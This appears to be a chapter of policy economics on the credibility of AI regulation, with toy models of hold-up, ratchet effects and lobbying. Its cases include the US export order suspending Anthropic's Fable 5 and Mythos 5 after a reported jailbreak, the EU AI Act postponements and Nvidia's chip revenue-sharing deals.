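A developer may accept a review even if it thinks refusing is unlikely to shut it out of the market. Suppose it can sell a model for six months before a better one replaces it, and a review delays the launch by 30 days. The delay costs it about a sixth of its profit, so it will accept the review if it thinks refusing carries at least a one-in-six chance of losing the whole market. That belief gives the government real influence over releases, but a developer can't work out from it which safeguards to build.

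### Export licences

The threat behind the June order comes from export law. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It used one on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This power is a much stronger penalty than anything in the state laws, and the government showed it was willing to use it against products people already relied on.

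An export licence is a weak rule for developers to plan around. Anthropic received the letter after release and without warning, so it could not have built safeguards in advance to meet a standard. The government moved second, which makes it the follower in the Stackelberg model. It can also withdraw a letter as quickly as it sends one.

Its legal basis is uncertain too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a hosted model amounts to an export of its technology. Users receive answers to their prompts but never see the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, although it covered foreign nationals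 from all countries. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. At least one litigant has challenged the letter in court, and a defeat for the government would make later threats less believable.

A published export rule would be easier to observe, but it may not last. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. The framework would have created an export category for model weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists possible replacements for the framework's chip controls, from a stricter worldwide licence to narrow measures against smuggling. A company planning a data centre could hardly have prepared for all of them.

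Export law thus gives the United States a credible threat but not a credible rule. A general licensing law could supply that rule. If courts treated a model's output as protected speech, such a law would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal. Those protections would also let developers know what they had to do.

### Registration in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures do not cover research or internal use.

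The standard is unusually easy to observe because TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, sets numerical pass marks. At least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 or more answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a list of questions it should not answer. These figures are closer to a safeguard floor than anything in the American or European rules, though many of the tests concern political content rather than the kind of harm in the running example.

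Enforcement is also easier for the Chinese regulator. A new service stays off the market until officials approve it, so they can block it by doing nothing, whereas in Europe a product stays on sale unless officials act. The regulator has registered hundreds of services, so buyers lose little if it rejects one more. Violations are harder to detect after registration, because a company can change its model, but officials can order the company to correct or suspend the service.

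A developer therefore has good reason to believe that it cannot launch a public service without passing the test, but less reason to believe that the pass mark will stay the same. The agencies that wrote the measures can replace them without a vote in the legislature, so they could tighten the test after a developer has trained its model.

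## When rules are rewritten after developers have acted

A regulator that cannot credibly commit to a rule can later soften it by postponing or waiving it, or tighten it after a developer has built a product to fit the old version. Developers that expect a softer rule delay complying, while those that expect a stricter one invest less or hide how well they could perform.

### Waiting for a softer rule

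Suppose a safeguard floor of 0.5 takes effect in a year. Meeting it costs the developer in the running example 0.05 if it starts now, or 0.10 if it waits and then rushes. If the government drops the floor in the meantime, a developer that waited pays nothing. Waiting therefore has the lower expected cost if the developer thinks the chance of the floor being dropped is above 50 percent.

The chance that the government will postpone a rule depends partly on how many developers prepare for it. If most of them wait, few products will comply by the deadline, and enforcing the rule would take the rest off the market. The government will then be tempted to postpone, like the government in Kydland and Prescott's example that builds dams because people already live on the flood plain. If most developers prepare, enforcement would do the public little harm. A developer that would comply if its rivals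 did may therefore wait because it expects them to wait.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing some of the AI Act's duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The law firm Cooley gives the old and new dates.

| Duties | Original date | New date |
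|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |

The delay came mainly because the technical standards were not ready, so companies would have had to prove compliance without knowing the benchmarks. The Council of the EU's June 2026 press release *Artificial Intelligence* also presents the change as a way to make Europe more competitive.

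Missing standards are a good reason to wait, but competitiveness is a more worrying one because governments could use the same argument again in December 2027. The legislators at least chose fixed dates. If they had tied the duties to the publication of standards, companies would have had to guess the publication date.

The case against the delay is that people these systems assess for jobs and loans must wait another 16 months for protection, and some may wait much longer. Cooley explains that if a company lawfully sells a system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. The postponement therefore gives companies 16 more months to bring exempt systems to market and a reason to avoid later redesigns, including ones that would make the systems safer. Many AI products change too often for the exemption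 to last, but software employers rarely update could keep it for years.

Companies that had prepared on time learned very late that they could have waited. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, but the new law took effect only on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. A company that needed more than three months to prepare had to start spending before it knew whether there would be a deal. Cooley's summary of the law mentions no compensation for companies that prepared on time, while less diligent rivals have so far avoided the expense. The early work keeps some of its value because the duties are still coming, but companies may have to redo part of it once the standards appear.

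Companies could reasonably conclude that the next deadline for high-risk systems may also move, but they would be wrong to assume the same of every date in the AI Act. The Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned.

The same law also made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems already on the market, and it can apply to a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers had about four months between the law's publication and the start of the ban, which may be enough time to add a filter but not to retrain a large model.

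### Why a developer fears a stricter rule

Suppose a developer has to spend 0.10 to launch a product that will earn it 0.16. If there is a probability *b* that the government shuts the product down before it earns anything, the developer expects to earn 0.16(1 − *b*). It launches only if this is at least 0.10, which requires *b* to be no more than 37.5 percent.

A developer that has already paid for safeguards has more to lose from a shutdown. If it also spends 0.05 on a safeguard level of 0.5 before the launch, it has 0.15 at stake and will launch only if *b* is at most about 6 percent. Fear of a shutdown therefore discourages careful developers more than careless ones, unless safeguards make a shutdown much less likely.

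Economists call this problem *hold-up*. One side makes an investment it cannot recover, and the other side then worsens the terms. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to fit earlier US export rules. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a special licence for it. The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales but China sanctions take a multibillion dollar toll* reports that the company wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chips could not be sold or used for anything else.

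The government may have had good security reasons for the change. Hold-up can occur even when a regulator acts in good faith, because it requires only that the developer bear a cost it would have avoided if it had known the later rule.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models raised the same problem for AI developers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards, and offered Mythos, which has fewer, only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Events then took the opposite order to the one in the running example:

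1. On 9 June, Anthropic released both models with safeguards it had chosen itself.
2. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.
3. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic held talks with officials and trained a new safeguard.
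4. On 30 June, the department lifted the order. Anthropic restored access the next day.

In the first section's inspection table, a developer gained by shipping a product before any rule existed, because nobody could refit it. But when a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can change it within weeks and the government can force it offline within hours, so Anthropic gained no such advantage by releasing its model first.

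The order followed a report by Amazon researchers about a *jailbreak*, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and what each side did next.

According to the White House adviser David Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the order after he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Fox Business' sources also say the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June executive order. They believe the jailbreak gave Fable users the full hacking abilities of Mythos.

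*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic itself says it had explicit approval. Anthropic's side also says that officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models, without describing the threat, and that it never refused to fix anything. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that in the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every other model it tested could too.

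Anthropic's technical claim is specific enough for outsiders to test, while the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion. But Anthropic chose to consult her, and the government may have had information it did not share.

The fix is consistent with both accounts. The new safeguard blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If the jailbreak was dangerous, the government got it fixed in under three weeks. Otherwise, the public lost access to a useful product for 18 days, and the restored version is slightly less useful.

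The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* reports that, under the terms that ended the order, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. These are promises about Anthropic's conduct, so the next developer still has no defined threshold that its model must meet.

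An 18-day suspension would not, by itself, deter many launches. A model sold for six months would lose about a tenth of its profit, which would fall from 0.16 to 0.144 and still cover a launch cost of 0.10. Even with a 68-day suspension, it would break even. But on 12 June, nobody outside the government could know how long the order would last.

Customers faced the same uncertainty. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find every tool that might call the suspended models and to prepare substitutes. A company that takes this advice will rely less on any one model, which reduces what the model's developer can earn.

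Investors were less deterred. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) named the risk of another shutdown as a threat to Anthropic's planned share offering. The company still sold about $81 billion of shares in November, according to the Associated Press, though investors might have paid more without that risk.

### Why a developer might hide what it can do

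A stricter rule can also punish a developer for performing well. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. A classic example is the Soviet factory manager who beat one year's target and could then expect a higher one the next.

The low-cost developer from the section on hidden costs pays 0.1*s*² for safeguards at level *s*. The regulator does not know this developer's costs and sets a floor of 0.4 for everyone. It then offers a bonus to any developer that reaches full safeguards. Going from 0.4 to 1 costs this developer 0.084, so a bonus of 0.09 looks large enough.

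But taking the bonus shows the regulator that the developer can afford full safeguards. The regulator will then require them the next year without a bonus, which will cost the developer another 0.084. Over two years, the developer will therefore refuse any bonus below 0.168, and each further year raises that minimum by 0.084. If the regulator could promise to leave the floor at 0.4, a bonus of 0.084 would be enough.

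AI developers could hide what they can do. A developer that had found a cheap way to stop jailbreaks might leave it out of its published test results, or one with a very capable model might run fewer tests of the model's abilities. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the June order that it could make AI labs less open with the government. Less openness would especially harm a regulator that relies on developers to report dangerous abilities.

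The evidence so far is mixed. After the order, Anthropic promised to be more open with officials by giving them earlier access to its models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. But it made those promises under pressure, and outsiders cannot see which tests a developer chooses not to run.

### Selling exceptions to chip controls

A government that can change a rule at will can also charge for changing it. In August 2025, four months after restricting the H20, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell it in China again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that the government had told Nvidia of this "expectation" but had not published a regulation requiring it. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 there, in return for 25 percent.

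Huang described the bargaining to members of Congress a year later. Trump had first asked for 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and they settled on 25, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026).

The terms for the H200, as of early December 2026, are more formal than the earlier deal:

- The Commerce Department considers each application separately instead of presuming that it will refuse. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits.
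- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers.
- The government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

The tariff works because of the other conditions. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so without those conditions Nvidia could ship them directly to China. But Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the department still presumes it will refuse exports to China from other countries. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States, where the government can tax them as imports. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips are taxed on the way in.

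The department has approved the sale of nearly 580,000 of these chips, but few are now being shipped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China, which is not bound by a bargain made with Washington, had been restricting imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on US technology. Washington has also tightened its controls since mid-November, including on data centres in third countries that serve Chinese customers, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

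The running example shows why the timing of such a bargain matters. The table gives the developer's profit, without safeguards, if the government takes a share of its revenue.

| Government's share | Price | Profit before launch cost | Profit after launch cost of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.060 |
| 15% | 0.62 | 0.124 | 0.024 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.101 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.045 | −0.055 |

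Before launching, the developer will accept a government share of 25 percent but not 50. (The 25 percent matches Nvidia's figure only by coincidence.) After the launch, it cannot recover the 0.10, so it will accept any share below 80 percent. A government that waits until then can ask for far more, but a developer that expects this will not launch.

Nvidia was in a better bargaining position than a developer with one product and one market. It sells the H200 in many countries, and the government collects money only on chips sold in China. That may be why Trump settled for half of his first demand. The rise from 15 to 25 percent could be a ratchet effect, if Nvidia's acceptance of the first deal showed that it could afford to pay more. But the H200 is also a better chip, so the rise alone is weak evidence of a ratchet effect.

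Selling exceptions to a rule may damage its credibility more than the size of the government's share does. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected in 2025 that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". A company that sees the government trade a security restriction for money will expect to negotiate the next one, and has more reason to spend money on changing it than on complying. Asked about a possible sale of Blackwell chips, Huang said Nvidia would "of course comply" with a 25 percent fee.

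### Ways to make a rule harder to rewrite

Putting a rule in a statute slows changes to it and makes them public. The EU took eight months to go from a proposal to a new date for high-risk systems, while the US government took about a day to go from Amazon's warning to an order against Fable. But a statute doesn't guarantee that a rule will stay the same, as the Omnibus shows, and it can also delay a change that the public urgently needs.

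A legislature can promise not to change a rule until a *sunset date*, when the rule expires unless the legislature renews it. If the product in the launch example earns its 0.16 evenly over two years, a 15-month guarantee from launch is enough to recover the launch cost of 0.10. Near the end of the guarantee, a developer that doubts the legislature will renew the rule has a reason to delay compliance, and one that expects a stricter replacement has a reason to delay its next launch. Restarting the guarantee for each new product would remove the reason to delay launches, but old and new rules would then apply at the same time.

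An independent agency, whose heads politicians cannot easily dismiss, protects a developer from personal and political quarrels. Sources in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attribute the Fable order partly to poor relations between Anthropic's leaders and the administration. An agency with a narrow legal mandate would have had less reason to care about those relations. Independence does not stop the agency from changing its own policy, however, so the law would also have to limit what it could change and how quickly.

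Compensation deals with hold-up most directly. If the government repays the launch cost of 0.10 whenever it shuts a product down, the developer never loses money by launching. Full repayment goes too far, because the developer would launch even a product with a 90 percent chance of a shutdown. Repaying half the cost would raise the highest chance of a shutdown the developer would accept from 37.5 to about 55 percent, and the developer would still lose money if a shutdown happened. The government could also pay only developers that had met the published standard. That would reward compliance, but it requires the government to publish a standard first.

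These devices differ in how well they keep regulators from softening rules. Compensating companies that prepared early would make postponement more expensive for the government, but sunset dates could make postponements more frequent.

### When flexibility is worth more than commitment

Risks from AI can change faster than a legislature can act. When the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on the H200, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The same argument can justify tightening a rule, and a small calculation shows when the argument is strong.

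At the running example's harm of 0.5 per unit, the product would not be worth a launch cost of 0.10 to the public. Suppose instead that each unit probably does 0.2 of harm but might do 1.0, and that the regulator learns the true figure just after the launch. Consumer benefit and profit still total 0.24 before the launch cost, and the developer sells 0.4 units. Welfare before the launch cost is therefore 0.16 if harm is low and −0.16 if it is high.

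The table compares three arrangements. In the third, the regulator can shut the product down for any reason, and the developer estimates a 40 percent chance that it will.

| Chance that harm is high | No shutdown allowed | Shutdown only if harm is high | Shutdown for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.044 | 0.052 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.004 | 0.028 | 0 |

If the chance of high harm is 5 percent, the regulator's power to shut the product down adds only 0.008 to welfare, so a firm commitment never to shut it down is nearly as good. If the chance is 20 percent, the same commitment makes the launch worse than having no product. Unlimited power performs poorly in both cases because the developer never launches.

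How long a commitment should last therefore depends on how quickly the risk could change. If a product has a 5 percent chance each year of turning out to be far more harmful than expected, the chance over four years is about 19 percent, so a one-year guarantee might be sensible where a four-year one would be reckless. On a slow-moving subject, such as which documents a developer must keep, even a ten-year guarantee would pose little risk to the public.

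Under the arrangement in the middle column, the regulator commits in advance to the evidence that would justify a shutdown, but waits for that evidence before deciding. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls for a statutory process based on technical facts.

Anthropic has since begun to draft one possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it and how easy it is to find. A law could require a suspension above a certain score and forbid one below it.

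Such a scale would not have settled the June dispute by itself. Anthropic would have given the jailbreak a low score for what it added, because other models could do the same, while Fox Business' sources believed it unlocked Mythos' full abilities. Developers also have an interest in a scale that gives most jailbreaks a low score. Someone independent of both sides would have to score the jailbreak, and do so within hours if officials thought attackers were already using it.

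## When developers lobby over the rule

Developers that help to draft a standard, as Anthropic and its partners are doing for jailbreaks, act before the regulator does. Lobbying of any kind adds a stage to the start of the game:

1. The developer offers the regulator support, opposition or information, depending on which rule it might choose.
2. The regulator sets the rule.
3. The developer chooses its price, its safeguards and whether to release.

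The regulator still picks the rule it prefers, but the developer's lobbying has already changed that preference. Anyone who predicts the rule from welfare alone will therefore expect a stricter one than the regulator chooses.

### What a lobbied regulator chooses

Suppose lobbying makes the regulator in the running example count each unit of profit as 1 + λ units. (This λ has nothing to do with the multiplier in the KKT conditions.) It then chooses the safeguard floor *s* that maximises

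0.04 + 0.2*s* − 0.2*s*² + λ(0.16 − 0.2*s*²).

The first three terms are welfare and the bracket is profit. The slope is zero at *s* = 0.5/(1 + λ).

| Extra weight λ | Floor | Profit | Harm to others | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.128 | 0.120 | 0.088 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.148 | 0.150 | 0.078 |

At λ = 0.25, the floor falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and profit rises by 0.018, which is the most the developer would pay for the change. The victims of fraud lose 0.02, but welfare falls by only 0.002 because the developer's gain offsets most of their loss.

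The first concession does especially little harm to the public. Lowering the floor from 0.50 to 0.49 adds about 0.002 to profit and makes the public worse off by 0.00002. Even a regulator that cares very little about the developer's support will therefore lower the floor somewhat.

### What the developer has to pay

In *Protection For Sale* (1992; journal version 1994), Grossman and Helpman model how politicians set tariffs when they care about both voters' welfare and campaign contributions. Interest groups say how much they will contribute under each possible policy, and the politicians then choose.

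In the running example, suppose that politicians value a unit of welfare as much as four units of contributions. If only the developer lobbies, the result is the same as with λ = 0.25, and the floor falls to 0.4. Welfare falls by 0.002, which politicians count four times, so the developer has to contribute only 0.008 to make up for their loss. The lower floor is worth 0.018 to the developer, which leaves it with a net gain of 0.010.

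If the people who suffer the harm also organise and bid, the floor returns to 0.5. In the model's usual equilibrium, the developer pays 0.0125 and the victims pay 0.010 for the same rule they would get if neither paid. Neither side can safely stop paying, because the floor would drop to 0.4 without the victims' money and rise to about 0.63 without the developer's.

Economists who fitted the model to 1983 data on American trade barriers found that the government gave welfare many times more weight than contributions. If the ratio were 50 to 1, the floor would fall only to 0.49. Trade barriers are very different from AI safety, though, and money is only one way to influence a regulator.

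The developer has a commitment problem too. No court will enforce a promise to pay for a vote, so the promise works only if politicians believe the support will arrive. A group that spends heavily for its friends and against its enemies in one election makes its promises easier to believe in the next.

### Why the public often doesn't bid

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), explained why the victims in such a game usually don't lobby. A few firms each have a lot at stake, while each voter has too little to make studying the issue worthwhile. His central thesis was that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Later writers called this *regulatory capture*.

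Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that weaken substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. He expected firms to prefer limits on entry over cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. On this view, an AI developer should favour a licence that its rivals find hard to get.

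One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out another explanation. Long railway hauls are common in thinly populated states, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people, so a government that cared only about the public might have set the same limits. They add that the theory had trouble explaining the deregulation of airlines and trucking a few years later, and environmental rules that industry opposed.

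A rule that suits an industry is thus weak evidence that the industry brought it about. For the same reason, the laws AI developers face are weak evidence of the developers' influence.

### What AI companies spend

Federal disclosures give a partial record of lobbying. The table's figures for Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories* (2026), and the others come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

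| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | up about 8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | up almost 12% |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | nearly eight times as much |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | up more than 330% |
| OpenAI | almost $3 million | up almost 70% |

Lobbying spending kept rising in 2026. In the first quarter, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, and by then it had spent more than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

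In a broader count, Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That figure overstates the firms' AI income because it includes the full fee when a client lobbied on AI and other subjects together, but it also leaves out spending on companies' own lobbyists and on advisers who do not have to register.

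These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 came to less than 0.02 percent of its revenue, while the payment of 0.008 in the running example is about 3 percent of the developer's revenue. Either these companies can buy the change they want cheaply, or most of their influence comes from something other than money.

Election spending is larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the November 2026 elections. Much of it went to *super PACs*, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment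 firm Andreessen Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, has support from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. This looks rather like the game with two bidders, in which both sides pay and policy hardly changes. But other legislators saw that the author of an AI law can face millions of dollars in opposition spending, and the election result can't show whether that made them more cautious.

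*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to closely contested races in the general election. Sledge argues that AI had become unpopular and the groups wanted to attract less attention. Grossman and Helpman's model suggests another reason to spend on safe seats. Money there barely affects who wins, but it may buy the goodwill of someone who will almost certainly be in office.

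### Three rules that became weaker

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue over severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky.

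Newsom's objection is serious, since computation is only a rough screen for risk. It also suited the companies that wanted a veto. The veto followed the lobbying, but the timing doesn't show whether the lobbying persuaded him or he reached the objection by himself.

The changes to New York's RAISE Act are better documented. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026, nine months before it was due to take effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions.

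| | Original act | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No release that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No such ban |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main duties fall on | Developers that spent over $100 million on computation | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
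| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Disclosure of owners | None | Statement at least every two years, with a fee to fund the regulator |

A section protecting whistleblowers was also removed. Cooley dates its removal to the 2026 amendments, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says legislators had already taken it out of the bill.

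WSHU (2025), a public radio station, reported that industry lobbyists pressed Hochul to remove the ban on unsafe releases and that she agreed. That is much stronger evidence than timing because it links the deletion to a specific request, but it doesn't show what she would have done if nobody had asked. She may have wanted New York's law to match California's so that developers could comply with both at once.

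Lobbying in California may also have shaped New York's law through copying. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul's opening proposal was nearly word for word California's SB 53, which legislators there had changed substantially at developers' request. New York's legislators then won back the 72-hour deadline and secured a new oversight office with wider powers than California's, which suggests that developers had not captured the legislature.

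A preference for profit alone also does not easily explain the size of the change. A floor of 0.5/(1 + λ) shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, whereas New York dropped its release standard entirely. Hochul may have doubted that the state could apply such a vague standard, or she may have expected Congress to override it.

The evidence is thinnest for the US government's pre-release review. In May 2026 President Trump abandoned a draft executive order that allowed 90 days for the review, and in June he signed one that allowed 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An earlier unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. Developers had a motive to seek a shorter review. For the model with six months of sales in the earlier example, a 90-day delay would cost half the profit, compared with a sixth for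 a 30-day delay. But Tom's Hardware does not say who asked for the cut, and the administration had its own reasons to make it because it wanted American models on the market quickly.

### When developers ask for rules

Some developers have lobbied in the other direction. In June 2026, after the order against Anthropic's models, AI executives who had supported deregulation said they would now prefer a formal framework (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, citing Politico). They wanted the government, which could sometimes block their products, to bind itself to a procedure.

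Other requests go further. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside AI companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

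Anthropic had already written to Newsom in October. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the procedure Anthropic asked for. Independent evaluators would report to California's attorney general, who could ask a court to stop a model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Five days later, OpenAI sent recommendations that supported shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not court orders.

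These people may mean what they say about the risk. Or each company may want a rule that binds them all, as the two firms in the supply chain did, because it would slow down if its rivals did but would lose customers and staff by slowing down alone.

The presidential adviser David Sacks interprets the lobbying less favorably. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily and stop asking for antitrust relief "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

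The economic argument behind such a charge is that a costly rule can help a firm if it hurts the firm's rivals more. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) cites drug approval and bank regulation in the United States, which impose fixed costs that large firms can bear more easily than small firms can.

Suppose the running example has two developers, which compete as in Cournot's model. Without a rule, neither builds safeguards and each earns 0.071. Safeguards would cost one of them 0.1*s*² and the other 0.4*s*². Under a floor of 0.4, both stay in the market and the low-cost developer's profit falls to 0.055. Under a floor of 0.5, the high-cost developer leaves because it would lose money, and the low-cost developer, now alone in the market, earns 0.135, almost twice what it earned without a rule. The low-cost developer would therefore lobby against the floor of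 0.4 but for the floor of 0.5.

The public also gains from the stricter floor. Welfare rises from 0.018 without a rule to 0.115 with it, because the two developers had been selling large amounts of a harmful product. A rule can still be good when its supporters have selfish motives. Carrigan and Coglianese make the same criticism of Stigler, who assumed that what helps an industry must hurt the public.

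The three motives do predict different behaviour when a bill gets down to details:

| Motive | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Concern about risk | Support a rule that reduces risk even if it costs the developer more than its rivals |
| Mutual commitment | Support a rule only if it binds every close rival and the government enforces it |
| Raising rivals' costs | Prefer large fixed costs, and oppose exemptions for firms that would struggle to pay them |

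Amodei's proposals apply to the leading companies, which does not fit a plan to burden start-ups. Leaders could still gain at the expense of companies just behind them. The proposed wait, for example, would preserve the leader's lead if every company had to wait, but would give rivals up to 90 days to catch up if only the company with the strongest model had to.

The request for court orders also fits poorly with Sacks's reading, because Anthropic's own models would be among the first a state might want to block. But Anthropic had just gone through a suspension that involved no court, so it may have seen court orders as an improvement.

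Sacks's suggestion that the companies simply slow down would not distinguish sincere concern from a desire for mutual commitment, because a developer that feared the technology might still continue if it thought a less careful rival would take its place. The evidence so far counts somewhat against a wish to burden small firms, but it does not distinguish between the other two motives. Letters carry little risk for developers, so the positions that lobbyists take on thresholds and exemptions in a bill that might pass would reveal more.

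### Influence through information

A developer can also weaken a rule without paying anyone. If it persuades an honest regulator that safeguards cost 0.25*s*² instead of 0.2*s*², the regulator will set a floor of 0.4, the same floor that a regulator with λ = 0.25 would choose. Nobody could tell from the rule alone whether the regulator had been misled or won over.

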